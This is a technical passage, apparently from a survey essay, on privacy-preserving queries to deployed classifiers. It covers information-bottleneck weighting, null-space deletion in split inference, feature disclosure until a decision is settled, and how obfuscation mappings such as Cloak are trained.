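The first inequality holds because I(X;Z) is at least I(Y;Z), and the second because I(Y;Z) is at most H(Y). Sending exactly the answer makes both equalities, so it is optimal for every β in this range. When β is strictly between 0 and 1, no other point on the curve does as well, because a message that carries anything besides the answer makes the first inequality strict, and one that loses part of the answer makes the second strict.

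Raising β from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore does not change which trade-off is best. At β = 1, all points on the sloping part are equally good, and above 1 the best message is a constant. At β = 0, all messages that determine the answer are equally good, including the raw picture.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) restates the standard result that, for convex problems, the solution of a constrained problem also solves the weighted problem for some weight. Here, if the budget is half a bit and H(Y) is larger than that, the weight is β = 1. But many other mappings also solve the weighted problem at β = 1, so choosing that weight does not single out the mapping Alice wants.

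She can still recover the height of the curve, F(r), from the weighted problem. Asoodeh and Calmon give F(r) as the smallest value, over β, of βr plus the best value of the weighted objective. For a deterministic classifier, this sum is βr + (1−β)H(Y), which is smallest at β = 0 or β = 1 and gives min{r, H(Y)} again. She can therefore calculate how much a half-bit message could reveal about the answer, but the weighted problem doesn't give her a mapping that sends one.

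### Answering only some of the time

Kolchinsky and colleagues call the mixture of answers and blanks a trivial solution. Their example is ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 1,000 classes. Under a tight budget, forgetting the picture at random does just as well on the bottleneck's two measures as merging border collies with golden retrievers and keeping both apart from teapots. A summary on the curve is therefore not necessarily meaningful.

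Alice doesn't need meaningful groups, and for her the trivial solution amounts to using the app on a random selection of frames. Once the phone has found the answer, no further optimisation is needed. But schemes with the same I(Y;Z) can differ in how certain the receiver is of the answer. With two equally common labels, sending the answer 53.1% of the time and a blank otherwise carries 0.531 bits, as does always sending a label that is wrong one time in ten. With blanks, the receiver is certain of the answer on more than half the frames, and no finite ε gives local differential privacy. With altered labels, the receiver is never more than 90% sure, and ε is ln 9, or about 2.2. The deployed classifier will also return some label for a blank, which the phone has to ignore.

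### Classifiers that are almost deterministic

A little randomness in the classifier does not help much. Kolchinsky and colleagues measure it by ε (unrelated to the ε of differential privacy), the total absolute difference between the joint distribution of X and Y and one in which X determines Y. If the classifier departs from its usual label once in 2,000 queries, ε is 0.001. For m labels and ε up to 1/2, they define

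γ = −3ε ln ε + 5ε ln m

and prove that, for any β between 0 and 1, the best mapping's leak is at most γ/β above H(Y) and at most γ/(1−β) below it. With ten labels and ε = 0.001, γ is 0.032 nats. At β = 1/2, the leak is then within 0.064 nats of H(Y), which is 2.30 nats if the labels are equally common. The bound soon becomes too loose to be useful. If the classifier departs from its usual label once in 20 queries, the margin at β = 1/2 is 3.7 nats, more than H(Y) itself.

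The two-label formula gives exact values. The table shows the β that an owner would need for three different leaks.

| I(X;Z), bits | β, label wrong 1 time in 10 | β, label wrong 1 time in 1,000 | β, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.617 | 0.996 | 1 |
| 0.53 | 0.552 | 0.994 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0.368 | 0.977 | 1 |

With one error in 1,000, almost the whole curve lies between β = 0.977 and β = 0.996. An owner who tried every tenth from 0.1 to 0.9 would get a leak of nearly a full bit each time and might conclude that no smaller leak was possible.

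Kolchinsky and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network to compress each image into two noisy numbers and predict the digit from them. They ran the training 20 times for each β, kept the best run, and found only three kinds of solution across all values of β. With no penalty, the two numbers carried about 8 nats of information about the image. With a small penalty, this dropped abruptly to ln 10, or 2.30 nats, which is just enough to identify the digit. With a larger penalty, it dropped to zero. The drop to zero came at β ≈ 0.45 rather than at 1, as the theory predicts, so even its position is hard to predict from β. They attribute the difference to practical details of the optimisation. They also trained the decoder as part of the network, so the experiment tests the standard bottleneck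 rather than a mapping placed in front of a deployed classifier.

### Making each further bit cost more

It helps to think of β as a price. On the sloping part of the curve, each bit of leak buys exactly one bit about the answer. If the price is below 1, buying every useful bit is best, and if it is above 1, buying none is best. Kolchinsky and colleagues repair this by squaring the information term:

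I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)²

The price of a little more leak is now 2βr, where r is the leak so far. Since the price rises with r, it is best to stop where it reaches 1, at r = 1/(2β), or at H(Y) if that comes first. With two equally common labels and information in bits, β = 1 gives half a bit and β = 2 a quarter. (Changing the units changes the solution. With information in nats, β = 1 gives half a nat, or 0.72 bits.)

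On MNIST, the squared objective did produce intermediate solutions, in which the network grouped the digits into clusters. The table compares the clusters that Kolchinsky and colleagues report with the theory's predictions, assuming the ten digits are equally common.

| β | Best leak in theory, nats | Clusters found | What they reveal about the digit, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.30 | 10 | 2.30 |
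| 0.2 | 2.30 | 6 | at most 1.79 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 3 | 0.64 |
| 2.0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

A larger β led to fewer clusters, as expected, but three of the four solutions carried less information than they should have in theory. At β = 0.5, the network put the digit 1 in one cluster, 7 in another and the other eight digits in a third. Groups of six, two and two would have carried 0.95 nats and scored 0.50 on the objective instead of 0.44. Other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently. The network could not represent the mixture of answers and blanks, which could have matched any chosen amount of leakage exactly.

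Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, show that the square is one choice among many. The penalty can be β u(I(X;Z)) for any increasing and strictly convex function u. The best leak then satisfies

F′(r) = β u′(r)

The left side is the benefit of a slightly larger leak, which never rises with r because F is concave. The right side is the added penalty, which always rises with r, so the two sides can be equal at only one r, even where F is straight. For a deterministic classifier, F′(r) is 1 on the sloped part of F, so an owner can work out in advance which β should give a chosen leak. For example, if u(r) = exp(ηr), then β = 1/(η exp(ηr)).

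The choice of u still matters in practice. If u is nearly straight, small errors in estimating the information bring back the old problem. If u grows very fast, widely different values of β lead to almost the same leak. Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues use this to target a chosen leak r*, with u(r) = exp(η(r − r*)). For MNIST with η = 200 and a target of 2 bits, their formula gives 1.974 bits at β = 1 and 1.963 bits at β = 8, so a penalty this steep effectively sets a budget for the leak.

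They also aimed for 16 bits on a set of questions with six possible categories, although naming a category takes at most 2.58 bits. That was a reasonable test of whether the method reaches its target. An owner who set the same budget would let the phone send over 13 bits more than an exact answer requires.

All these repairs rely on F being concave. The announced coin guarantees this when the phone can use any mapping, but F may not be concave when the phone is limited to the mappings that one particular network can represent. Ramirez and colleagues give a simple problem whose trade-off curve bends the wrong way: minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit. With a fixed weight on sin x, the minimum is always at one end of the range, so no weight gives the constrained solution. Squaring sin x doesn't help, because the minimum is still at one of the ends.

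### Why the KL-fidelity objective responds to β

With the KL-fidelity objective of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, the best probability q of keeping the label changes smoothly with β in the example with two equally common labels, even though the classifier is still deterministic.

The mappings are the same in both problems, and only the scores differ. If the phone keeps the label with probability q and sends a stock picture to match, I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) both equal 1 − h(q) bits. For the bottleneck, all these mappings lie on the straight line and tie at β = 1. The KL-fidelity loss is −ln q, and one more nat of leak reduces it by

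1 / (q ln(q/(1−q)))

This benefit is very large when q is near 1/2, and falls to 4.1 at q = 0.6, 0.51 at q = 0.9 and 0.22 at q = 0.99. Because it keeps falling as q rises, each penalty weight β leads to a different q, and the penalty doesn't need to be convex.

The coin example shows where the bend comes from. If the phone sends the answer 53.1% of the time and the plain grey picture otherwise, the leak is 0.531 bits. The grey picture gets the right label half the time, so the averaged response is right with probability 0.766. The loss is therefore 0.386 bits, compared with 0.469 bits on a straight line between full fidelity and a random label. Altering one label in ten has the same leak and a loss of 0.152 bits.

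The benefit of another nat also falls steadily if the loss is the share of wrong answers, which involves no logarithm. The benefit is then 1/ln(q/(1−q)). But if Alice judges each query separately by KL divergence, every positive β leads to the same exact mapping. Whether a sweep works therefore depends on the loss as well as the classifier.

### Setting a budget and reporting the result

An owner with a firm limit can let the training procedure adjust the weight. Ramirez and colleagues describe the usual method, in which the weight rises while the model is over its limit and falls while it is under. For a leak budget r and a step size η, the update after each training step is

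β ← max{0, β + η (I(X;Z) − r)}

They tested the idea on a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target, although they acknowledge that a finer search might have found a weight that did. The adjustable weight hit it for 15 of 20 step sizes.

For a deterministic classifier and the standard bottleneck, the plain version of this method is likely to oscillate. The best mapping reveals the whole answer when the weight β is below 1, so β rises, but it reveals nothing when β is above 1, so β falls again. Ramirez and colleagues recommend damping the updates in such cases, and damping made their cosine example converge at every limit they tried. They accept fixed weights when the owner has a preference but no firm limit.

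In either case, β describes the result poorly. Ramirez and colleagues write that a penalty coefficient "has no meaning on its own", and the two-label example supports this. At β = 1, the leak is 0.24 bits under the KL-fidelity objective, 0.5 or 0.72 bits (depending on the units) under the squared bottleneck, and anything from 0 to 1 bit under the standard bottleneck.

A practitioner should report the fidelity and information that the mapping achieves, with units, and give β only as a training setting. They should measure both on held-out inputs, because a mapping that meets its budget on the training data may exceed it on new data. Since I(X;Z) is usually an estimate, they should also name the estimator and state whether it gives an upper bound. Others can then check a claim such as "the label stays the same on 90% of new frames, and each frame reveals at most 0.53 bits".

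## If the ideal message reveals only the answer, why ask the classifier?

With a deterministic classifier, Alice's phone must find the raw picture's label before it can choose a stock picture to send. By then it already has the answer she wanted and could warn her without sending anything.

The same problem arises with any non-random mapping that keeps every answer, not just one that uses stock pictures. Such a mapping leaks H(Z), because the raw picture determines the message. The message in turn determines the answer, so H(Z) = H(Y) + H(Z|Y). The leak reaches its minimum of H(Y) only when H(Z|Y) = 0, which means one message per label. With ten driver activities, Alice's phone would then send only ten different pictures. It could send each of them once, store the ten replies in a table and never contact the company again. The phone needs the classifier only if its messages are too varied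 for a table, and such messages reveal more than the answer.

### Reasons to ask anyway

The ideal mapping, followed by a ten-row table, labels pictures exactly as the company's classifier does, so it is a working copy of the model. A company may refuse to share its model, but it would then object to Alice's phone having the copy too. Its refusal would therefore explain why Alice doesn't have the classifier, but not how her phone could have the mapping. Some models are also poorly guarded. Raval and colleagues note that their system can easily extract a classifier embedded in an app.

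The same argument applies if the phone is too weak to run the classifier. The mapping and the table together do the classifier's job, so the mapping can't need much less computation than the most efficient program that does that job. In Raval and colleagues' test, the device was powerful enough anyway. A handwriting app took 36 milliseconds per image when it ran its neural network on a tablet and 338 milliseconds when it called the same network in the cloud.

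Raval and colleagues also object to local classification because the output may itself be private. It may be, but a mapping that preserves the output reveals it to the company, whereas trusted software on the phone could show it only to Alice.

A better reason is that Alice can't change the app, which sounds the alarm and accepts only pictures. Her phone could run a copy of the classifier in its trusted software, then give the app a stock picture to enter the result. The ideal mapping is useful here as an adapter between the two programs, but the phone still needs the copy of the classifier.

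Sometimes the answer counts only if it comes from the official system. Suppose an insurer gives a discount to drivers whom its own system rates as attentive. Even if Alice can predict her rating exactly, she still needs the insurer to issue it. But a stock picture of an attentive driver would prove nothing about her, so the insurer will want true data that it can check. Alice can therefore withhold some of her data but can't replace it.

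If the owner wants to learn something from the classifier, then, obfuscation makes sense mainly when the mapping is much cheaper than the classifier. A cheap mapping can't work out the answer, so it can't tell exactly which details are irrelevant, and it has to let some of them through. (Text prompts raise a similar difficulty. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) measures the least that a prompt must disclose for a given model to remain useful, but finds that even frontier models struggle to predict this minimum.)

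### Removing what the next layer ignores

Samragh, Triastcyn and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Information Obfuscation for Split Inference of Neural Networks*, build a mapping that takes little compute and requires knowledge of only one layer. In split inference, a phone runs the first few layers of a neural network and sends the resulting list of numbers, z, to a server that runs the rest. The server first multiplies z by a weight matrix, W, which the phone also knows. The phone can therefore send a different list, z′, as long as Wz′ stays close to Wz.

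Samragh and colleagues start from a budget problem. If M is the server's part of the network and b is the largest acceptable change in its output, the task is to

minimise I(z′;z) subject to ‖M(z′) − M(z)‖ ≤ b

Like fidelity, this constraint compares one output with another. Solving it for the whole network would take too much computation on the phone, so the method replaces M with its first layer and requires ‖Wz′ − Wz‖ ≤ b.

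The singular value decomposition shows which parts of z matter to W. It writes any matrix as W = UDVᵀ, which amounts to three steps. The matrix measures z along a set of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, giving coefficients α_k = v_k · z. It multiplies each coefficient by a singular value s_k, which is never negative. Then it rotates the result into the output space. If the phone replaces each α_k with α′_k, the output changes by

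‖Wz − Wz′‖ = √( Σ s_k² (α_k − α′_k)² )

Directions with a singular value of zero make up the null space, and the phone can delete them without changing the output. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 128 outputs has at most 128 nonzero singular values, so the phone can delete at least 872 directions. It then uses the budget b on the remaining directions, setting their coefficients to zero one at a time, starting from the smallest singular value. It shrinks the last coefficient only as far as the budget allows. Samragh and colleagues prove that this order is best for independent Gaussian features of equal variance, using a shortcut from mutual information to entropy.

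Suppose W has rows (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0), and z = (1, 2, 5). Then the directions are the three coordinate axes, and the singular values are 3, 0.1 and 0.

| Numbers sent, z′ | Server's result, Wz′ | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 5) | (3, 0.2) | 0 |
| (1, 2, 0) | (3, 0.2) | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (3, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (3, 0) | 0.2 |
| (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0.2) | 3 |

Dropping the 5, the largest number, doesn't change the output. Dropping the 2 changes it by 0.2, and dropping the 1, the smallest, changes it by 3. With a budget of 0.2, the phone needs to send only one coefficient, the 1, because the server knows the directions and can rebuild the list.

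Deleting the null space doesn't reduce accuracy, but it requires computation on the phone. The remaining coefficients and Wz can each be computed from the other, so the server gets the same information as if the phone had sent Wz. Samragh and colleagues count each coefficient as 1/m of the work of a layer with m outputs, so computing all m takes as much work as the layer itself. The phone has in effect moved the split one matrix multiplication further into the network. If it keeps doing this, it ends up running the whole classifier and has only the answer left to send. Deleting weak components as well reduces the work to m′/m of the layer's, where m′ is the number of coefficients the phone keeps.

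Samragh and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets.

| Dataset | Answer to keep | What the attacker tries to infer |
|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | Digit | Which of 100 people wrote it |
| FaceScrub | Gender | Which of 530 people it shows |
| UTKFace | Gender | Race, in five categories |
| CelebA | Smiling or not | Gender, makeup, lipstick and three others |

The attacker knew the whole system and trained a network on the obfuscated features. Samragh and colleagues report that deleting the null space lowered attack accuracy at every split layer without reducing accuracy on the intended task. Allowing task accuracy to fall by 1% lowered attack accuracy further, and allowing 5% lowered it further still. Attacks were also less accurate when the phone ran more layers.

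In most cases the method beat adversarial training, even though adversarial training was given the attribute to hide. On CelebA, the phone sent a single coefficient. This made attacks much less accurate, except at detecting high cheekbones and an open mouth, which tend to go with a smile. A network trained adversarially to hide gender did hide it, but attacks could still detect makeup and lipstick.

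But the provider had to train the network for this. Samragh and colleagues removed varying shares of the components during training so that the network would tolerate their loss, and they pushed the features towards uncorrelated Gaussian values. If a provider has already deployed an ordinary network, a phone that knows W can still delete the null space, but these tests don't show how much more it could delete before accuracy suffers.

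### When the receiver can guess what is missing

Deleting a component hides it only if the receiver can't work it out from the others. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) derives a lower limit on the reconstruction error of any attacker, even one who knows the mapping and the distribution of inputs. This limit covers mappings that add no noise, for which an earlier bound gave zero.

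For Gaussian data and a linear mapping, the lower limit on the attacker's mean squared error is the variance left in the deleted directions once the attacker knows everything else. If the third number in the example has a variance of 4 and is independent of the other two, the attacker's error on it is at least 4. If its correlation with the first number is 0.99, the limit falls to 4 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 0.08, even though the phone deletes the same component. This is a good reason to train for uncorrelated features, as Samragh and colleagues do, though such features can still depend on each other in nonlinear ways.

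The server can exactly recover a weak component that the phone still sends. In the example, it receives 0.2, divides by 0.1 and gets 2. Hwang and colleagues' noise-free limit is therefore zero if the mapping preserves some trace of every direction. In practice, they treat directions below one ten-thousandth of the strongest as deleted, which gives a higher limit but assumes that the attacker can't use very faint signals. No attack in their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, another standard image dataset, beat the limit. For deep networks, the limit was often far below the attacks' error, so either the limit is loose or better attacks exist.

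*InfoDecom* (2025) combines deletion with noise. It removes the low-frequency part of each picture, which matters most to human vision, passes the rest through retrained layers on the phone, and adds Gaussian noise before sending the result. It starts from the observation that existing defences reduce accuracy most when the phone runs only a few layers, as one would expect, since a few layers do too little processing to separate the information useful for classification from the rest.

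Choosing the components separately for each input creates another leak. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) examined phones that send only the largest 5% of a layer's numbers, along with their positions. They trained a network to reconstruct faces from these messages, then used face recognition to match each reconstruction to one of 211 people.

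| What the phone sends | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|
| All numbers | 38.4% |
| Largest 5%, with positions | 24.9% |
| Positions only | 24.5% |
| Largest 5%, at random positions | 1.1% |
| (Chance) | 0.47% |

Almost all the information about identity was in the positions. The positions still gave 20.8% when the reconstruction network was tested on people who were not in its training data.

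Samragh and colleagues' directions are the same for every input, so if a phone always sends the same number of coefficients, its choice of which ones to send reveals nothing. If it instead applies the distortion budget to each input separately, the number of coefficients reveals something about the input. With a budget of 0.2, the input (1, 2, 5) needs one coefficient, but (1, 3, 5) needs two, because dropping the 3 would change the output by 0.3. The length of the message therefore shows whether the second number is larger than 2.

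### Disclosing features until the decision is settled

When an official decision requires true data, the data's owner can still withhold any that would not affect the decision. *Data Minimization at Inference Time* (Tran and Fioretto, 2023) describes a method in which people disclose their features one at a time and stop once the undisclosed ones can no longer change the outcome.

Their example is a lender that approves a loan if

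Job − 0.5 × Location + 0.5 × Income ≥ 0

where each feature lies between −1 and 1. The lender already knows each applicant's job, while location and income are sensitive. For an applicant whose job scores 1, the total can't fall below 0, so the lender can approve the loan without asking anything. For an applicant whose job scores −0.9, the total could be anywhere from −1.9 to 0.1. If this second applicant discloses a location of 1, the total is at most −0.9. The lender can refuse the loan without learning the applicant's income.

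Tran and Fioretto call a set of disclosed features a core feature set if it settles the decision with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the other features may be. At δ = 0 there is no room for error. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Test whether the features disclosed so far form a core set. If so, stop and return the decision.
2. Otherwise, estimate for each undisclosed feature how uncertain the decision would be, on average, once the person disclosed it. Choose the feature that leaves the least entropy.
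3. Ask for that feature, update the distribution of the remaining ones, and return to step 1.

For a linear classifier at δ = 0, the test takes a single pass, because the undisclosed features can move the score by at most the sum of their absolute weights. For δ above zero, Tran and Fioretto treat the features as jointly Gaussian. The score then has mean m and standard deviation σ, and the probability of approval is Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a neural network, they sample values of the undisclosed features and check that the decision stays the same, so even δ = 0 gives no guarantee.

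The answer depends on who runs the procedure. A phone that had the lender's classifier and all the applicant's features could compute the decision itself, so it would have no need to ask the lender. If the lender runs the procedure, neither side knows the outcome at the start, because the lender lacks the features and the applicant lacks the classifier. The applicant has to trust that each question is necessary, since an honest-but-curious lender asks only what the procedure requires, but a dishonest one could ask for more.

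The idea of requesting only the necessary features predates this application. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) covers systems that decide which feature to obtain next and when to stop, often because tests are slow, expensive or invasive. Decision trees do something similar automatically. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out, a tree uses only the features on the path to its answer, whereas most neural networks and linear models require all of them.

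Tran and Fioretto report that people may need to disclose as little as 10% of their information to get the same accuracy. They tested logistic regression and small neural networks on six standard datasets. With neural networks at δ = 0, people disclosed less than half of their sensitive features, and only a tenth in the best case. Allowing δ up to 0.1 reduced this to 5% and changed accuracy by at most 0.005%.

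These percentages count only the sensitive features. In the main tests, Tran and Fioretto randomly chose two to five features to treat as sensitive and assumed that the lender already knew the rest. With five sensitive features, 10% is an average of half a feature per person, so at least half of the people disclosed none. This is a real reduction in disclosure, but it depends on how much the lender already knew.

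The percentages also count a feature as either disclosed or not. The second loan applicant has to give an exact location, but any value above −0.8 would lead to the same refusal, so a yes-or-no question would have been enough. *SoK* (2025), a review of data minimisation, notes that feature selection in general has the same weakness, because it reduces the number of features but keeps the selected ones in full detail.

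### What stopping reveals

The lender learns nothing more from the questions stopping, because Tran and Fioretto's test for when to stop uses only the classifier, the distribution of features and the values already disclosed, all of which the lender has. The choice of the next question depends on the same information, so it reveals nothing more either. The decision also adds nothing, because the procedure computes it from the disclosed features.

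The lender can still make inferences about the undisclosed features, and step 3 calculates those inferences. If income and location are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8, disclosing location removes 64% of the variance in income, which a count of disclosed features doesn't measure.

An observer who sees only the questions can also learn about the replies. Suppose the observer knows that an applicant's job scores −0.9 and that the lender always asks for location first. If the lender then asks for income, location can't have settled the decision, so it must be −0.8 or lower, which narrows it to a tenth of its range. Adapting each question to earlier replies reduces the number of questions but makes the replies easier to infer, a trade-off that *Private Sequential Learning* (2018) studies in general. A lender that asked everyone the same questions would avoid this leak but collect more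 data.

Stopping would also reveal more if the phone looked at all the features before choosing which to send. Tran and Fioretto use such a method as a benchmark, searching every combination for the smallest core set. Suppose a phone did this and preferred to disclose location whenever either feature alone would settle the decision. The lender could then infer from a message containing only income that location was −0.8 or lower. The choice of what to send depends on values that the phone withholds, as with the positions in Hoefler and colleagues' experiment.

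Even a well-run procedure can disclose more than the answer alone would. Sonna, Grastien and Benn (2025), in *Beyond Verification*, describe a university that pays a supplement to tutors who are sick, and to PhD students who are experienced or work extra hours. Everyone knows who is a PhD student and who is experienced, but illness and extra hours are private. If a tutor who is not a PhD student gets the supplement, an observer can conclude that the tutor is sick. If an inexperienced PhD student gets it, the reason could be illness or extra hours, so the decision alone doesn't reveal whether the student is sick.

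If the university asks for features one at a time, an inexperienced PhD student who is sick and works no extra hours must disclose the illness to get the supplement, whichever question comes first. The ideal message would reveal only that the student is sick, works extra hours, or both. A student who is sick and also works extra hours can keep the illness private only if the university asks about the hours first.

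Early stopping inside a classifier can leak in the same way. Multi-exit networks save time by returning an answer as soon as an intermediate layer's prediction has high enough confidence, so the response time shows where the computation stopped. *Weaponizing the Exit* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a passive observer inferred the predicted class from this information. Its own attack assumes a malicious provider that trains the network so that inputs with a chosen private attribute tend to stop at a particular layer. The provider sees only response times, not inputs or outputs. Across ten attributes, 79% of the inputs that the attack flagged had the attribute, and it flagged 71% of the inputs that had it. Accuracy on the intended task fell by less than 1.3%, so a user would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

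## How is a mapping learned for a classifier that can only be queried?

The exact algorithm fills in a table with a row for each raw input and a column for each message. For Alice's camera, this table would be too large to store even if the phone had only ten stock pictures to choose from, because a picture of 80 by 60 pixels with 256 grey levels can take about 10¹¹⁵⁶⁰ values. Motion sensors are no easier, because their readings are continuous. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational information bottleneck*, call the Blahut–Arimoto approach infeasible for deep neural networks.

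The usual replacement is a neural network that works out the row when a picture arrives. Training it takes a loop:

1. Take a batch of training inputs. For each input x, let the network produce a message z, with the help of random noise if the mapping is random.
2. Get the classifier's output on each z and compute the fidelity loss.
3. Compute a stand-in for I(X;Z) that needs only the batch.
4. Multiply the stand-in by β and add it to the loss. Change the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the total.
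5. Repeat with a new batch until the total stops falling.

If the owner draws one message per input in step 1, the loop scores each query separately. The KL-fidelity objective scores the average output instead, so the owner has to draw several messages for the same input and average the classifier's outputs before the comparison.

Step 2 also needs something to compare the output with. Getting Y from a remote service would mean sending the raw input, and all the systems described below use the true label instead. The raw training data then stays with its owner, but somebody has to label it, and the mapping is trained for accuracy rather than fidelity to the classifier's original outputs. An owner who wants fidelity can train on public pictures, which she can send to the service without revealing anything about herself, and use the classifier's outputs as labels.

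### An upper bound on the leak

For a given picture, the network's message probabilities k(z|x) are usually easy to compute. The overall frequency p(z) is not, because it averages k(z|x) over every possible picture. Alemi and colleagues replace it with a distribution r(z) that they can write down. For any r,

E[ln k(Z|X)/r(Z)] = E[ln k(Z|X)/p(Z)] + E[ln p(Z)/r(Z)]

The first term on the right is I(X;Z). The second is D(p‖r), which is never negative. Therefore

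I(X;Z) ≤ E[D(k(·|X) ‖ r)]

and the bound is too high by exactly D(p‖r). The exact algorithm relies on the same inequality: its separate unknown h(z) plays the part of r(z), and setting h equal to p closes the gap.

Alemi and colleagues use messages that are lists of numbers. The network computes a mean mᵢ(x) and a standard deviation sᵢ(x) for each number, and the message is zᵢ = mᵢ(x) + sᵢ(x)εᵢ, where εᵢ is standard normal noise. Writing the noise separately lets the loop differentiate through mᵢ and sᵢ. If r is also standard normal, the penalty for one input is

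D(k(·|x) ‖ r) = ½ Σ (mᵢ² + sᵢ² − 1 − ln sᵢ²)

Suppose the message is a single number, with mean +1 for distracted frames and −1 for attentive ones, and a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula gives 0.82 nats. If the two kinds of frame are equally common, the true leak is 0.63 nats, and the most any message could reveal about the kind of frame is 0.69. The bound is loose but safe, because it overestimates the leak. It also goes to infinity as the noise shrinks to zero, so it is useless for a mapping without noise.

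Alemi and colleagues represented each picture in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 256 noisy numbers. At β = 0.001 the network misclassified 1.13% of test digits, against 1.38% for an ordinary network of the same kind. Errors rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, where the information about the picture fell below the 3.32 bits needed to identify one of ten digits.

They trained the decoder along with the mapping, which Alice cannot do. She could add a second network on the phone that turns the noisy numbers into a picture the deployed classifier accepts. The picture depends on the raw frame only through those numbers, so by the data-processing inequality the same bound applies to the picture.

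### Getting a learning signal

For step 4, the owner must know how the loss changes when the message changes. If she has the classifier's parameters, she can compute this by differentiating through the classifier. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the classifier for each training message, and no training data has to leave her machine. Raval and colleagues trained Olympus on the ten-driver dataset in about ten minutes on one GPU.

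The Olympus paper also suggests that Olympus could query a cloud service for its class probabilities. But its training step differentiates through the classifier, and probabilities alone do not provide a derivative. The handwriting app test used the same mapping for the tablet and cloud versions, so it does not show that a mapping can be learned from queries alone.

Without the parameters, the owner can train a local copy of the classifier and differentiate through that. In *Not All Features Are Equal*, Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2021) tried this with Cloak, a system that suppresses features the classifier does not need. They trained the target classifiers on one half of CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and trained copies with a different architecture on the other half. The mapping learned through the copy also worked well on the target smile detector, which was right on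 91.8% of raw pictures and 91.3% of pictures with a third of their features suppressed. However, the copy alone was right 90.9% of the time, so the owner could have run it locally and sent no data, with accuracy 0.4 percentage points lower than from sending the suppressed pictures to the target.

A copy trained on true labels learns the task but not the behavior of a particular classifier. To match that behavior, the owner should train the copy on the classifier's outputs, which requires querying it and exposes the inputs she sends. Sending public images avoids exposing private ones, but the copy may then be unreliable on frames that look different from the public ones.

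The third option is to estimate gradients from queries. The owner shifts the message z by a small amount h in a random direction u, then by the same amount in the opposite direction, and compares the losses:

g = u [L(z + hu) − L(z − hu)] / 2h

If the entries of u are independent standard normal numbers, g is close to the true gradient on average, but a single estimate is mostly noise. For a message of d numbers, the estimate's mean squared length is d + 2 times that of the true gradient, so an estimate for a picture with 4,800 pixels is typically about 69 times too long. With 10,000 training pictures, 100 passes and one direction each time, training takes two million queries. At 338 milliseconds per query, the time the handwriting app needed for each answer from the cloud, that is nearly eight days. The receiver also sees every message, including those sent before the mapping has learned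 to hide anything. If the service returns only labels, most estimates will be zero, because a small shift rarely changes a label.

A mapping with fewer parameters takes fewer queries to learn. A mapping with one noise scale for each block of 10 by 10 pixels has 48 parameters, so 96 evaluations of the average loss, two per parameter, give the whole gradient.

A fixed menu of messages avoids estimation altogether. Suppose the phone may send only one of 4,096 public pictures. The owner queries each picture once, which takes 23 minutes at the same speed, and stores the answers c(y|z). She can then compute

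ĉ(y|x) = Σ_z k(z|x) c(y|z)

and its derivatives for any mapping without another query, even if a deterministic service returns only labels. The penalty becomes easy too, since p(z) is just a list of 4,096 frequencies, and no message can reveal more than log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. The catch, as with any stock pictures, is that the network ends up as another copy of the classifier.

Whichever kind of query she uses, the owner relies on the provider to answer truthfully during training. A dishonest provider could return scores that steer the mapping towards messages that the provider finds informative. Raval and colleagues argue that an app's provider has an interest in cooperating because wrong scores would spoil the app's own results. They leave the dishonest case to future work.

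### Noise on the features that do not matter

Cloak adds independent normal noise to each feature of the input, such as one colour value of one pixel, and learns how much noise each feature can take before the classifier suffers. The same noise scales serve every input. For such a mapping, the variational bound has a simple form. If feature i has variance vᵢ and its noise has variance σᵢ², the best choice of a normal r with independent entries gives

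I(X;Z) ≤ ½ Σ ln(1 + vᵢ/σᵢ²)

(Mireshghallah and colleagues print a version with the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix in place of the variances, which is not valid in general when the noise differs between features.)

They then simplify the penalty, and the loss they actually train on is

−ln[(1/n) Σ σᵢ²] + λ × (classification loss)

Here n is the number of features, and λ works like 1/β. This rewards a high average noise variance, which does not guarantee a low bound. For two features that each have variance 1, noise variances of 12.5 and 12.5 give a bound of 0.08 nats. Noise variances of 24.99 and 0.01 have the same average but give a bound of 2.3 nats, because the second feature receives almost no noise.

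After training, most noise scales are close either to zero or to the maximum allowed. Cloak replaces the features that can take a lot of noise with constants, which it trains separately to keep the classifier as accurate as possible. These constants preserved accuracy better than noise did because they look more like the classifier's usual inputs. The mapping adds almost no computation, raising the time for one ImageNet picture from 14.5 to 14.8 milliseconds. The choice of features reveals nothing about the input because it is the same for every input.

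Mireshghallah and colleagues report that Cloak cut mutual information by 85.01% across three image datasets, with an average accuracy loss of 1.42%. On small face pictures classified by gender, the figures were 85% and 2.7%. Even if the estimates are accurate, the remaining 15% may still be a lot. If a face picture held only 1,000 bits, 150 would remain, while the gender label needs at most one.

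Further tests measured what an attacker could infer from CelebA pictures prepared for the smile detector. Attackers trained on raw pictures could no longer detect black hair or glasses better than chance once Cloak suppressed 95.6% of the features, which lowered smile accuracy by 5.16%. Attackers who retrained on suppressed pictures did better than chance until 98.3% of the features were suppressed, at which point smile accuracy fell to 78.9%. The second test is the relevant one if the receiver has the mapping.

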